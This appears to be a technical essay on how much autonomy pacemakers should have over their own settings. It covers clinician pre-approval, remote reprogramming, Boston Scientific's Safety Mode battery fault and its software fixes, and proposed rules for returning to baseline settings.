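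In *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, Awan and Raza (2026) ask researchers to publish the time from alert to review, the share of false alarms and the steps for escalating an urgent alert. Their paper is about children with implanted devices, but the same information would show whether a clinic could supervise automatic changes after they are made.

### Changes that cannot wait

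Even the fastest recorded human response is far too slow for some faults. *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an emergency room where a remote expert guided the reprogramming of patients' devices. The average response time was 2.3 minutes, or 138 beats at 60 beats a minute, with the patient and the equipment already in the room. At the same heart rate, a median alert review time of 1.18 days is about 102,000 beats.

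If pacing pulses stop triggering heartbeats in a patient who depends on them, the device has to raise the voltage before anyone could read a message about it, however many staff are available. The clinician must therefore approve a rule in advance that specifies what the device may do, under which conditions, and within what limits. Every automatic function in today's pacemakers depends on this kind of approval or on a factory setting that nobody changed.

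Advance approval protects patients only to the extent that the clinician understands the rule being approved. In the case Johnsrude and Lau describe, the doctors had accepted an atrial capture test without knowing that it would pace the ventricles through a failed lead. A useful approval screen would list what the device does during its tests as well as the values it may set afterwards.

### Getting an approved change into the device

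When a clinician later approves a pacemaker's proposed change, the new setting still has to be sent to the implant. In 2026, this usually means bringing the patient and a programming device together.

With several manufacturers' devices, the expert can now work from outside the clinic. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Prasad, Tietz and colleagues, 2026) studied BIOTRONIK's LiveSupport, which lets a company representative see or control the programmer at the patient's side. Some of the researchers work for BIOTRONIK. US clinics used the system in 38,943 sessions between April 2022 and April 2025. In 93% of these, the representative took control with the local clinician's permission. The clinician could take back control at any time, but the person changing the settings was usually an employee of the manufacturer. If approval is meant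 to be an independent check on the manufacturer's software, this arrangement weakens it.

Prasad and colleagues have weak evidence for calling the system safe. They received no reports of adverse outcomes, but they did not track lost connections and had no data on how many sessions changed a setting.

Remote reprogramming has also reached patients' homes. Kloosterman, Rosman and colleagues tested and reprogrammed Medtronic devices over a mobile internet connection, but a technician had to carry the programmer to each house (*Remote-control Interrogation, Testing, and Reprogramming of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, 2023). *Realtime Remote Programming in Patients Carrying Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of urgent cases in China in which specialists changed settings remotely.

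Remote reprogramming is further along in heart monitors that do not pace. *Real-world Characterization and Use of Insertable Cardiac Monitor Remote Programming* (Mahajan, Frost and colleagues, 2022) followed 8,238 patients during the first year in which clinics could reprogramme one such monitor remotely. Clinics reprogrammed 24% of the devices and made 82% of all changes remotely. A bad setting on such a monitor cannot stop the heart, though it can cause a false alarm or a missed recording.

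The 2023 consensus expects engineers to solve the technical problems of remote pacemaker reprogramming fairly easily. It would still exclude some high-risk functions from remote use, such as the test in which a clinician deliberately provokes an arrhythmia. Until remote reprogramming is available, a pacemaker that proposes a change and needs approval will usually have to wait for the patient's next visit. The clinician would be better prepared for that visit, but the patient would not get the new setting any sooner.

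### Where each setting belongs

The table sorts the main changes. Entries marked "Practice" describe what implanted pacemakers already do or what clinicians already reserve for themselves. Entries marked "Proposal" are judgements based on the six questions.

| Change | How soon a wrong change could do harm | Placement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the pulse voltage after loss of capture | Months, through battery drain | Device acts alone | Practice |
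| Lower the pulse voltage, with a check on every beat | Seconds, but a backup pulse follows | Acts within range and reports | Practice |
| Lower the pulse voltage in a dependent patient, with no check between tests | Seconds | Proposes and waits | Proposal, stricter than practice |
| Adapt sensitivity from beat to beat | Seconds | Acts within range and reports | Practice, though reports may lack detail |
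| Make sensing permanently more sensitive in a dependent patient | Seconds | Proposes and waits | Proposal |
| Adjust the rate-response slope | Days to weeks | Acts within range and reports | Practice; reporting each change is a proposal |
| Change the lower rate by a small step | Hours to weeks | Acts within range and reports; waits if the patient is dependent | Proposal |
| Raise the upper rate | Minutes, during exertion | Proposes and waits | Practice |
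| Adjust the AV interval | Usually weeks or longer | Acts within range and reports | Practice; reporting each change is a proposal |
| Switch pacing mode briefly under an approved rule | Seconds to hours | Device acts alone | Practice |
| Change the pacing mode for good | Seconds to months | Proposes and waits | Practice |
| Turn off a faulty optional sensor | Days, through sluggish pacing | Device acts alone, then alerts | Practice |
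| Turn off a pacing lead or resynchronisation | Seconds to months | Proposes and waits | Practice |

In rows marked both "proposes and waits" and "practice", clinicians make the decision today, and the device at most sends an alert that prompts them to decide.

The same setting can appear twice because the direction of a change matters. Raising the voltage needlessly only shortens battery life, but lowering it in a dependent patient needs either a check on every beat or a clinician's consent. This rule would be stricter than current practice, since some routines now lower the voltage between tests without checking each beat. It would also shorten battery life somewhat for dependent patients, and a few of them might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

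Changes to sensitivity are harder for the device to check than changes to voltage. It can check a voltage change by looking for the heart muscle's response, but it has to assess a sensitivity change using only the signal that the change altered. If the change causes oversensing, the device's records will suggest that the patient no longer needs much pacing, so the change looks successful.

Changes to the upper rate need a clinician's approval, mainly because a pacemaker can't detect chest pain. A patient with narrowed coronary arteries may be comfortable at 120 beats a minute and in pain at 135. Only the patient can report the pain, and the clinician may know the patient's limit from an exercise test or a scan.

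### Off by default, or free to adjust

Knilans, a children's heart specialist in Cincinnati, would delegate much less than this. His editorial on the nightly pauses makes three proposals. First, manufacturers should ship every algorithm switched off unless it has been shown to do more good than harm in a large population. Second, clinicians should be able to run each algorithm in the clinic while they watch the patient's heartbeat, as they can with an ordinary threshold test. Third, they should turn off any algorithm that doesn't help the particular patient, and strongly consider a portable heart recording after implantation or after activating an algorithm. He doubts manufacturers will act soon, if ever, so he thinks the third proposal matters most for now. His own clinic turns off all algorithms at implantation and adds them back as a patient's needs change.

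The second proposal is the best of the three. A clinician watching one atrial capture test would have seen the young man's pauses within about a minute, without anyone having to guess the mechanism. Clinicians would need to repeat the test when a lead failed, because a test on the day of implantation only shows that the routine is safe with working leads. The proposal also suits only fast routines, since a clinician can't watch a device retune its rate response over three weeks.

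Timing also matters for portable recordings, which need to be made after the relevant functions turn on. Patel and Tanel point out that hospitals usually monitor patients just after the operation, but functions such as capture management generally turn on one to three months later.

The first proposal depends on what counts as a benefit. A strict reading would keep adaptive CRT off, because AdaptResponse did not show a clear benefit. Knilans also treats children and people born with heart defects, whose leads fail unusually often. An 80-year-old with two sound leads and a slowly rising threshold may be safer with capture management on. Defaults still matter a great deal, because clinics often leave them unchanged. Foo and Stiles report that Medtronic and BIOTRONIK ship their atrial threshold routines switched on, while Boston Scientific and Abbott set theirs to monitor only. Some implanting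 centres in New Zealand follow the company representative's advice on whether to change the default.

Komp, Boggaram and colleagues worry about the opposite error, leaving patients poorly paced between visits. They suggest the device could evaluate a new setting using the daily activity it already records, which would spare the patient exercise tests and questionnaires. However, the myPACE figures cast doubt on daily activity as a measure.

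It is also unclear how many patients would benefit from a better setting. In the *Large Controlled Observational Study on Remote Monitoring of Pacemakers*, clinicians changed the programme at 30% of first visits after implantation but at only 15% of later routine visits. Most patients may have been well paced by then, which would leave a learning device little to improve. It is also possible that nobody looked for an improvement in patients who didn't complain, which would support the case for such a device.

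The two positions are partly compatible, since Komp, Boggaram and colleagues would also limit what the device may try. They disagree mainly over who must prove what. A learning controller would have great trouble meeting Knilans's first condition, because it would learn a different rule for each patient. A trial could show that the learning method helps on average, but no large population would have used the rule that any one patient's device had learned. The clinician-set range would have to make up for that missing evidence, which is a good reason to keep it narrow at first.

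### Assistance, and who is liable

A third position is that medical AI should only assist. *Artificial intelligence in ventricular arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* (Antoun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging principle that such tools should be "assistive, not autonomous", with clinicians supervising and sometimes overriding them. The principle is meant for software that predicts dangerous heart rhythms and sends alerts. It is sensible for that use because a doctor deciding whether to implant a defibrillator usually has days to think. Applied literally to pacing, it would forbid the backup pulse, which a pacemaker must deliver before a clinician could approve it.

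Patients whom researchers have asked seem to share the principle. Antoun, Li and colleagues cite an interview study of people at risk of sudden cardiac death, who wanted physicians to make the final decision and to weigh the software's prediction against the patient's circumstances and values. Views about predictions may not apply to pacing, though. Someone whose pacemaker has adjusted its own voltage for ten years might be content with that and still want a say in a higher resting heart rate. The interviews support asking patients about changes they would feel, but provide little evidence about changes nobody would notice.

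Liability is divided in a similar way. According to legal experts cited by Antoun, Li and colleagues, a clinician can be liable for failing to take reasonable care in checking an AI's output, just as for misreading a test. Some scholars would hold the maker liable when the software acts on its own, and makers might need insurance for this. A doctor could one day be negligent for ignoring a tool with proven benefits. There is little case law on these points, and regulators impose separate duties of oversight.

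For a pacemaker, this would put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer when the device acts alone, and on the clinician when the device proposes a change and waits for approval. If a change within a clinician-set range harms a patient, responsibility is harder to assign, because the manufacturer wrote the rule, the clinician chose the range, and the clinic may have had the report for a week without opening it. A court would want to know who set the range, which software version was running, and when somebody first read the report. The device and the clinic's system should store all three, and designers should decide on this before a lawsuit arises.

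### Scales of autonomy and approval in advance

Formal scales partly describe these arrangements. The American Medical Association sorts AI into three classes for its billing codes. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it, while augmentative software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way. Both require a clinician to interpret the result. Autonomous software draws its own conclusions without a clinician being involved at the time, and it has three levels. At the lowest level, a clinician must act before anything happens. At the highest, the software starts the treatment and a clinician must step in to contest it.

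Under the billing codes' definitions, a program that predicts arrhythmias is at least augmentative, so "assistive" has a looser meaning in the phrase "assistive, not autonomous" than in the codes.

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission on medical equipment with some autonomy, divides the work more finely. It treats autonomy as the capacity to monitor, generate options, select one and carry it out with little or no help from an operator. Applied to pacing, the scheme looks like this:

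| Arrangement | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture management set to monitor only | Device | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| Device proposes and waits | Device | Device | Clinician | Device |
| Device acts within a range | Device | Device | Device | Device |

The two scales record who does the work, not how dangerous it is. A device that moves the lower rate between 60 and 64 beats per minute would get the same label as one that moves it between 30 and 150, although the second could kill a patient. The six questions are therefore still needed to decide who should do the work.

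A new feature of Abbott's CardioMEMS system lets clinicians approve changes in advance, though to drug doses rather than pacing. The system's sensor sits in the artery to the lungs and measures the pressure there, which can rise weeks before a patient with heart failure feels worse. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Approves New Capabilities for Abbott's CardioMEMS HF System*, reports that the FDA approved the feature, called Dynamic Treatment Plan, in October 2026. A clinician sets rules for one patient that link changes in pressure to changes in medication, and the software can then send each instruction straight to the patient's phone. Abbott planned to release the feature by the end of 2026.

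The feature does well on several of the six questions. The sensor measures what the drugs are meant to change, harm usually builds up slowly, and the clinician has approved each rule. The patient also has to take the pill, and someone who feels dizzy can call the clinic first. A pacemaker lacks this safeguard and applies its new setting whether or not the patient is awake, so a similar plan for pacing would need narrower limits.

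### One change in two patients

Two hypothetical patients have single-chamber pacemakers in VVI mode with a lower rate of 60 beats per minute. Their clinicians have set a range of 50 to 70 for that rate. In both patients, the software identifies 50 as better because it would save battery and reduce pacing of the right ventricle.

The first patient has complete heart block, permanent atrial fibrillation and no adequate rhythm of her own. The device paces every beat, so reducing the lower rate from 60 to 50 beats per minute would immediately slow her resting heart by a sixth. Each beat would then have to deliver 20% more blood to maintain the same output, which a stiff or weak heart may be unable to do. The device can't measure whether her heart is compensating. She might feel faint the same afternoon, and the clinic might not read the device's report until two days later. She should also have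 a say in whether longer battery life is worth some tiredness. The device should therefore propose the change and wait for a clinician's approval.

The second patient's heart beats about 75 times a minute and pauses for a few seconds once or twice a week. At the new setting, the device would pace after 1.2 seconds without a beat instead of 1.0. He is very unlikely to notice the change, and the device can count the beats it paces before and after it. The device can therefore start lowering the rate without a clinician's approval and report what it has done.

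If the software had proposed 70 instead, the second patient might have needed more caution. If his heart slowed to 65 at rest, a device that hardly ever paces would, with a lower rate of 70, pace for most of the night. The 2023 consensus cites studies that link heart failure to pacing the right ventricle for more than 33% or 40% of beats. That harm takes months or years, so a report would still come in time, but only if it included the share of paced beats, because "lower rate changed from 60 to 70" would look harmless on its own.

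The range of 50 to 70 does not control how fast the device moves within it. Two further limits can do that, one on each step and one on the total drift from the baseline programme:

|new rate − present rate| ≤ 2 beats a minute, at most once every two weeks

|new rate − baseline rate| ≤ 6 beats a minute

With these invented but plausible numbers, the second patient's rate would change as follows:

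| Week | Lower rate | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Begins |
| 2 | 58 | Changes and reports |
| 4 | 56 | Changes and reports |
| 6 | 54 | Changes and reports |
| 8 | 54 | Proposes 52 and waits |

If a clinic reads its alerts within a few days, the two-week interval gives it time to object to one step before the next. The drift limit protects patients whose clinic does not read its alerts. Without that limit, the rate would reach the edge of the range in ten weeks, well before a yearly visit. The steady climb to the maximum rate in the blood-pressure trial showed that a limit on steps alone is weak protection.

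The baseline must stay fixed until a clinician approves a new programme. If clicking "report received" counted as approval, the device could change the rate by another 6 beats a minute after each quarterly review. If the range moved with the baseline, the rate could fall from 60 to 36 in a year without any single report showing a change of more than 2.

Small changes to different settings can also add up. On the earlier rate-response curve, a slow walk produces 78 beats a minute. If the device raises the lower rate from 60 to 66 and moves the activity level for everyday exertion from 30 to 25, the same walk produces 85, even though each change could be within its own limit. To catch this, the device could run the day's sensor readings through both the baseline and current programmes and compare the resulting pacing rates. If the average difference exceeded a limit set by the clinician, the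 device would stop adjusting and request the clinician's approval.

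## Fallback modes and return to earlier settings

A pacemaker that stops adjusting itself still has to pace, so someone must decide in advance which settings it will use. The obvious choice is the baseline programme, which the device can restore only while its memory and software still work. For worse faults, implanted pacemakers already have simpler fallback modes, but these can do harm. Boston Scientific has reported four deaths connected with a battery fault that triggers one of them, Safety Mode.

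### Kinds of fallback

The last row of the table is a proposal. The others describe devices now implanted.

| Fallback | Trigger | Resulting settings | Ends by itself? | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise response | Continuous electrical noise | Fixed-rate pacing that ignores sensed signals | Yes, when the noise stops | Usually nobody at the time |
| Power-on reset | A voltage drop or memory error restarts the processor | Normal pacing again, usually within a second | Yes, unless resets repeat | Possibly nobody |
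| Safety Mode | Three resets within about 48 hours | One set of emergency values for all patients | No | The clinic, by remote alert or at a visit |
| Lead safety switch | Abnormal electrical resistance in a lead | Pacing and sensing through the lead tip and the pacemaker's case | No, a clinician must switch it back | The clinic |
| Magnet response | A magnet held over the device | Fixed-rate pacing in most models | Yes, when the magnet is removed | Whoever holds the magnet |
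| Automatic MRI mode | A scanner's magnetic field, within a set time window | The mode a clinician chose for the scan | Yes, after the scan | The clinic, from the device's records |
| Return to baseline | Signs that an automatic change has gone wrong | The baseline programme, with safety corrections | Only if the rule permits another attempt | The clinic and the patient |

The noise response handles interference that hides the heartbeat, for instance from an electrical surgical tool. The pacemaker can't detect whether the heart is beating, so it paces anyway, because an unnecessary pulse is usually less dangerous than a missing one. This works for continuous noise but not for separate bursts, which the device can count as heartbeats.

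Staff can use a magnet to force fixed-rate pacing quickly without a programmer, but they need to know which pacemaker the patient has because responses differ between models. According to *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Medtronic's leadless Micra does not respond to magnets, so staff must reprogramme it before surgery in a pacemaker-dependent patient. The Nanostim, a leadless model recalled in 2016, paced at a fixed rate under a magnet and returned to its previous programme within five seconds of the magnet's removal.

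The lead safety switch changes a lead from bipolar to unipolar when the lead seems broken. Most leads are bipolar, with two electrodes near the end, and the device measures between them. If one conductor fails, the tip may still work in a unipolar circuit, which uses the pacemaker's metal case as the second electrode. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes patients in whom this switch made matters worse, because the unipolar circuit picked up noise and the device withheld pacing. Two of them had significant pauses and needed early surgery. Doctors did not understand the cause at first and simply switched the leads back to bipolar, but in five patients the same lead switched to unipolar again.

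### Safety Mode, value by value

Boston Scientific designed Safety Mode for a pacemaker whose processor, program code or memory has failed. It runs on separate, minimal hardware and cannot rely on the patient's stored settings, which may be corrupt. Every patient therefore gets the same settings, and no clinician can change them. A guide for clinicians (Boston Scientific, 2026) compares them with the factory settings. The company explains only the choice of unipolar leads; the other reasons below are inferences from what each setting does.

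| Setting | Safety Mode | Factory value | Probable reason | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | VVI, with both ventricles paced in CRT | Depends on the model | Needs no atrial lead | Atria and ventricles fall out of step |
| Rate per minute | 72.5 | 60, or 45 in CRT | Supports most patients at rest | Overrides a slower natural rhythm |
| Pulse | 5.0 V for 1.0 ms | 3.5 V for 0.4 ms | Captures even if the threshold has risen | Twitching muscles and a drained battery |
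| Sensitivity | Down to 0.25 mV | Down to 2.5 mV | Detects weak natural beats | Oversensing |
| Leads | Unipolar | Programmable | Not every patient has a bipolar lead | Picks up signals from chest muscle |
| Magnet response | Off | Programmable | Keeps the hardware simple | Removes a quick remedy for oversensing |

Most of these choices are reasonable individually. Clinicians can't programme a rate of 72.5 beats a minute, so this rate also helps staff recognise the mode on a heart recording. But the last three values together are dangerous for a pacemaker-dependent patient. At 72.5 beats a minute, the device waits 828 ms for a natural beat before it paces. If the patient pushes up from a chair and the chest muscles produce a signal every half second, the device can count each signal as a heartbeat and restart the wait. After six seconds of effort, the patient has missed about seven beats.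 Holding a magnet over the chest would force an ordinary pacemaker to pace, but it has no effect in Safety Mode.

Dependence may also make oversensing more likely. *A Fortuitous Syncope* describes a patient with an implanted defibrillator who began to faint during upper-body movement only after doctors had deliberately cut the heart's own conduction. Many such devices become gradually more sensitive after each beat, and they reach maximum sensitivity sooner after a paced beat than after a natural one. A patient whose every beat is paced therefore spends more time at the setting most prone to oversensing. Safety Mode also varies its sensitivity automatically. If it does so in the same way, dependent patients are the most exposed to oversensing and have the least natural rhythm to fall back on.

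Safety Mode has a noise response that should force fixed-rate pacing, but muscle signals evidently get past it. Boston Scientific (2024) warned doctors that arm exercises and similar tests do not predict which patients will have this problem.

In CRT patients, Safety Mode can worsen heart failure over days or weeks, even if they never faint. It still paces both ventricles but no longer follows the atria. If the atria beat 60 times a minute, the device paces the ventricles at 72.5, and the two contract out of step. If the atria beat 90 times a minute and the patient's conduction works, natural beats arrive first and the device withholds its pulses. The left ventricle then contracts late again, which is the problem CRT was meant to correct.

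Other manufacturers' backup modes seem to cause fewer of these problems. Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's database of adverse events from 2014 to 2024 for *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*. Of 648 major events, 537 involved Safety Mode, 80 Abbott's backup mode and 31 Medtronic's reset mode. These totals are weak evidence about design, because the database doesn't count how many patients entered each mode and a battery fault had pushed many Boston Scientific devices into Safety Mode. The causes are better evidence, since reports mentioned oversensing or withheld pacing in 204 of 354 fainting events in Safety Mode and in none of 71 in the other two modes. Reporters may describe events differently, especially after a publicised recall, but differences in reporting alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

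Fixed-rate pacing would remove the risk of oversensing but endanger patients whose hearts still produce some beats of their own, so no single set of values suits everyone. A designer could build two emergency modes into the hardware, let the clinician choose one at implantation, and have the device store that choice separately from the main memory. The clinic would have to update the choice if the patient later became dependent on pacing.

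### How a battery fault set off Safety Mode

Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family of pacemakers includes several product lines, among them CRT models. In some of the batteries, uneven manufacturing left too high a concentration of lithium salts, which raised the internal resistance as the battery aged. A battery's voltage drops when it delivers current, and the drop grows with its internal resistance. These pacemakers draw the most power during radio communication. In an affected device, a radio session could pull the voltage below the minimum and cause a reset. The next session could cause another, and a third reset within 48 hours made Safety Mode permanent.

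Clinic checks and remote monitoring, the two ways of finding a fault, could therefore trigger this one. Boston Scientific reported in its December 2024 notice that about 70% of Safety Mode events happened during clinic checks. An event in the clinic is alarming, but someone is there to see it. The rest happened during patients' daily lives, and two pacemaker-dependent patients died after such events.

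By then, the company had confirmed 697 malfunctions among about 203,000 affected devices, or 1 in 291. The risk was higher in CRT pacemakers, with 178 malfunctions among about 21,000 devices, or 1 in 118. Both figures understate the lifetime risk, because the fault appears only when a battery has about four years or less remaining, and many of the devices had not reached that point.

The risk had already risen steeply in an older device family, INGENIO. In a June 2021 letter republished by the Cardiac Society of Australia and New Zealand (CSANZ), Boston Scientific told doctors that pacing would resume within one second of a reset and that the device would enter Safety Mode without delay. Its *INGENIO EL and CRT-P Battery High Impedance Update* (2023) corrected this. The company had received 15 reports of pauses as devices switched to Safety Mode, an emergency mode that had to start on a weak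 battery. Some pauses lasted up to about 20 seconds, and three pacemaker-dependent patients had died. The battery fault had affected up to 8% of devices at nine years and up to 49% at eleven.

By August 2025 the company had counted 1,360 Safety Mode events across the roughly 1.8 million ACCOLADE family devices it had distributed. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries reported by 18 March 2026. FDA's earlier notice, *Pacemaker Recall*, listed two deaths and 832 injuries.

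Replacement operations probably make up a good part of the 2,557 injuries, because early replacement of the pacemaker is the most common outcome of the fault and US reporting rules count an injury as serious if it needs surgery to prevent lasting harm. This would also help explain why there are more injuries than Safety Mode events. An unplanned operation is still harmful and carries a risk of infection, but it is a different kind of harm from collapsing at home.

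Safety Mode is much more dangerous for patients who depend on pacing or resynchronisation than for patients overall. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (August 2025) cites a study by Caughron and colleagues at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. Among patients at risk of harm whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode, 52% had a major complication, such as fainting, an injury from a fall, a pause in the heartbeat or death.

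Finding these patients quickly depends on the clinic. A Boston Scientific defibrillator in Safety Mode beeps 16 times every six hours, but the company lists no such signal for its pacemakers. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) warned that only an office visit or remote monitoring can identify the mode. A patient without a working home monitor might go unnoticed for months. The battery drains faster during the delay, since each emergency pulse uses about five times the energy of a pulse at factory settings. Pacemakers normally keep three months of battery reserve for scheduling a replacement, but the company warned that this reserve might not last in Safety Mode.

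The Heart Rhythm Alliance, a patients' charity, describes Safety Mode as only a bridge to replacement, but the replacement operation is also risky. The device can detect interference from the surgeon's electrical cutting tool as heartbeats, and lifting its case out of the chest breaks the unipolar circuit and stops pacing. For a patient who depends on pacing, the surgical team needs another source of it ready before the operation starts.

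### The software update and its own faults

In August 2025 Boston Scientific released software that tests the battery every day with a radio burst lasting milliseconds. The software acts in two stages:

1. If the battery's resistance looks too high, it sends an alert that the voltage is too low for the remaining life.
2. If nobody replaces the device and the resistance keeps rising, it switches off the long-range radio before the voltage drops can cause repeated resets. Clinicians can still reach the device with a wand held over the chest.

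This is a better fallback for a failing battery than Safety Mode because it removes the function that causes the voltage drop without changing the patient's pacing programme. Safety Mode counts resets whatever their cause, so it treated a power shortage as though the processor or memory had failed, and then used more power for pacing.

The August notice presented the update as eliminating the risk that this fault would trigger Safety Mode outside the clinic. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) of September qualified that claim and described two unintended behaviours. The software did not switch off every radio function. The device still woke its receiver briefly to check for a remote-monitoring session, and those small power draws could still lead to Safety Mode. A magnet near the device could also make the daily test misread the battery and switch off the long-range radio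 in a healthy pacemaker. The patient then lost remote monitoring, and the device could not turn the radio back on by itself. The company still strongly recommended the update, since pacing and sensing continued to work and the alternative was preventive surgery.

A second update on 19 March 2026 fixed both behaviours. According to the FDA, it also fixed a third that the company had found internally, in which the battery status could get stuck. No patient had reported the battery status problem.

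The March letter to doctors, Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), also revised the estimate of battery life. In August the company had expected normal battery life if the software prevented Safety Mode. It now estimated that 7.6% of CRT pacemakers and extended-life dual-chamber models would need early replacement because the test had switched off their radios. Those devices would lose 10.9% of their expected life on average, or about 13 months out of ten years. The company therefore extended the recall to all devices of these two types. The FDA notes that the first-stage alert may be oversensitive, so some of these replacements may be unnecessary.

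With the first update, the remote-monitoring system raised an alert when the radio turned off, but with the second, it only lists the patient as "not monitored" after 14 days. An unplugged home monitor can put a patient on the same list, so a busy clinic might easily mistake a failing battery for an unplugged monitor. The first-stage alert should normally arrive earlier, but a battery that is already poor when the software is installed can skip that stage.

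In the clinic, communication through a wand could still trigger Safety Mode in dependent patients who had no remote monitoring and whose CRT or extended-life device had three years or less remaining. Boston Scientific was developing a further update to improve the battery test. The FDA last revised its page on 12 June 2026, adding a timeline but no new fault or remedy.

### Fallbacks that return by themselves

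Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) creates fields that a pacemaker can wrongly detect as heartbeats. Staff usually switch the device to an MRI mode before the scan and switch it back afterwards. Some newer devices can make both changes automatically. With BIOTRONIK's MRI AutoDetect, a clinician chooses the MRI settings and opens a time window of up to 14 days. If the device detects a scanner's magnetic field during the window, it changes to those settings, then returns to the permanent programme after the scan.

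The device itself makes the switch in both Safety Mode and automatic MRI detection, but the two differ in almost every other way. A scan is a planned event with a clear beginning and end, and the device's memory is intact, so the device can use settings chosen for the patient. Patients need different settings. *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a study of remote reprogramming around MRI scans, reports that a specialist chose fixed-rate pacing in 34 of 50 cases and no pacing in 16, so a single preset would have been a poor choice in many of them.

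The window limits how long a false detection could affect the patient. However, if the hospital postpones the scan past the window's last day, the device will enter the scanner in its ordinary mode unless someone opens a new window. Staff therefore still need to check the device on the day of the scan, although they no longer have to remember to switch it back afterwards.

MRI scans seem unlikely to cause a device to enter a deeper fallback mode. *Evidence to support magnetic resonance conditional labelling* reports no electrical resets and no wrongly withheld pacing, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3% for serious safety events. One patient's defibrillator needed urgent replacement a week after a scan because of a battery-status fault, but the device was already under a manufacturer's warning.

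Automatic returns can also be part of a pacemaker's daily operation. The SafeR pacing mode paces only the atrium while the patient's own conduction reaches the ventricles, switches to DDD when conduction fails, and switches back when it recovers. *Safety and efficiency of ventricular pacing prevention with an AAI-DDD changeover mode* compared 314 patients using SafeR with 318 in permanent DDD. Five patients fainted and 26 died in the SafeR group, compared with nine and 30 in the DDD group. There was no sign that the repeated switching did harm, although the numbers are too small to exclude a modest difference.

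Returning to the earlier programme is not always best for the patient. In the MRI study, the earlier programme was safe enough to return to, but the specialist decided after the scan to change the permanent settings of eight participants, for instance by turning on rate response.

### A return rule for an adaptive device

An adaptive pacemaker would need a rule for undoing its own changes. The rule proposed here applies only while the processor and memory are working properly. The device stores two copies of the baseline programme, each with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect corruption. It also stores the baseline's approval date and the main measurements from that day, such as the capture threshold. If neither copy passes its check, the device must use a fixed backup mode.

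As a rule, the device should restore all the settings together. Suppose the baseline has an upper rate of 150 beats a minute, an AV interval of 150 ms and an atrial refractory period of 250 ms after each ventricular beat. The device has since lengthened the AV interval to 200 ms and lowered the upper rate to 130. If it restored only the upper rate, it would be using a combination of settings that nobody had approved. The atrial channel would be refractory for 450 ms, so the ventricles could follow the atria only up to about 133 beats a minute, despite the restored limit of 150.

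How long the device should wait before returning depends on how soon the fault could hurt the patient. It should respond at once to lost capture, a crashed controller or a patient who reports feeling faint after a change. With slower signs, such as a growing share of paced beats, waiting avoids false alarms. If an unimportant fluctuation crosses the limit on 5% of days, and the days are independent, the device would return needlessly this often:

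| Days in a row above the limit before returning | Needless returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 18 a year |
| 2 | Slightly fewer than 1 a year |
| 3 | About 1 in 23 years |

Three days is a good choice for a problem that takes weeks to do harm. Readings on consecutive days aren't independent, though. A patient with flu may have unusual readings for a week, so the true rate of needless returns would be higher.

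The device also needs protection against switching back and forth. If it returned to its earlier settings whenever it paced more than 25% of ventricular beats and resumed adapting below 25%, it would switch every few days in a patient who hovered around that figure. To prevent this, it could return after three days above 30% and resume adapting only after two weeks below 20%.

The device could still keep repeating a failed change. Suppose it raises the lower rate from 60 to 64 and the share of paced beats climbs to 40%. It returns to 60, the share falls to 10%, and after two weeks the readings look good enough to try again. The device raises the rate, with the same result. If each 17-day cycle includes three days on the bad setting, the patient would spend about 64 days a year on it. Good readings at baseline show only that the baseline works, not that the change has become safe.

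A limit on retries breaks the loop. The device could wait two weeks before adapting again after the first return and four weeks after the second. After the third, it would stop adapting until a clinician intervened. The patient would then spend about nine days in total on the bad setting. The device should not retry at all after lost capture or fainting, because that would be much harder to justify. The count should remain until a clinician clears it, because slow failures could continue indefinitely if it expired after, say, a month.

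When the device reaches the limit, it should stay in the corrected baseline with adaptation off. Safety Mode shows the danger of letting a simple count trigger a switch to worse settings. After three resets in 48 hours, devices switched permanently from programmes that suited their patients to one that sometimes did not, although the battery, not the programme, had caused the resets.

The device should send its report before it turns off anything needed to send it. The report should give the cause, the settings before and after the return, and whether the device will try again. If the cause is urgent, the patient should also get a message, perhaps on a phone, with instructions on where to seek help. The device should not resume autonomous changes if the clinic doesn't respond, but stay at baseline.

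### When the baseline has become unsafe

Suppose a clinician approves a programme in March for a pacemaker-dependent woman with a capture threshold of 0.75 V. The baseline output is 1.5 V, twice the threshold. By September the threshold has risen to 1.8 V, and capture management has raised the output to 2.3 V. Then the activity sensor, which has no role in setting the pulse voltage, fails, and the device returns to baseline. If it restores every stored value, it paces at 1.5 V. Because this is below the threshold, none of the pulses capture, and she could faint within about ten seconds.

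Returning to earlier settings in response to lost capture would be even more counterproductive. If the threshold jumped to 2.4 V overnight, the device would make pulses that were already slightly too weak much weaker.

The pulse voltage therefore has to be an exception to the rule of restoring everything. With the pulse width unchanged, the device should use the highest of three values:

return voltage = max(baseline voltage, present voltage, 2 × latest threshold)

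In September this gives a pacing output of 3.6 V, the highest of 1.5, 2.3 and 3.6 V. After the overnight jump it would give 4.8 V. If the latest threshold measurement had failed or was out of date, the device should go straight to a high output such as 5 V and measure again. A few days at that output use little battery life. If even the maximum output failed to capture, perhaps because the lead had moved, no stored programme could help and the patient would need emergency care.

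The device should then check capture at every beat, with a backup pulse available throughout. Routine measurements can interrupt that backup. Kam describes a patient whose ventricles stood still for eight seconds after a pulse failed to capture. The pacemaker measured its battery drain for ten seconds every 11.25 minutes and could not deliver backup pulses during that time. These gaps made up only 1.5% of the day, but the patient's capture threshold happened to rise temporarily during one of them. A software change cut the measurement to once a day and raised the output by 1 V while it ran. After returning to earlier settings, an adaptive device should postpone all optional tests until it has confirmed that pacing works.

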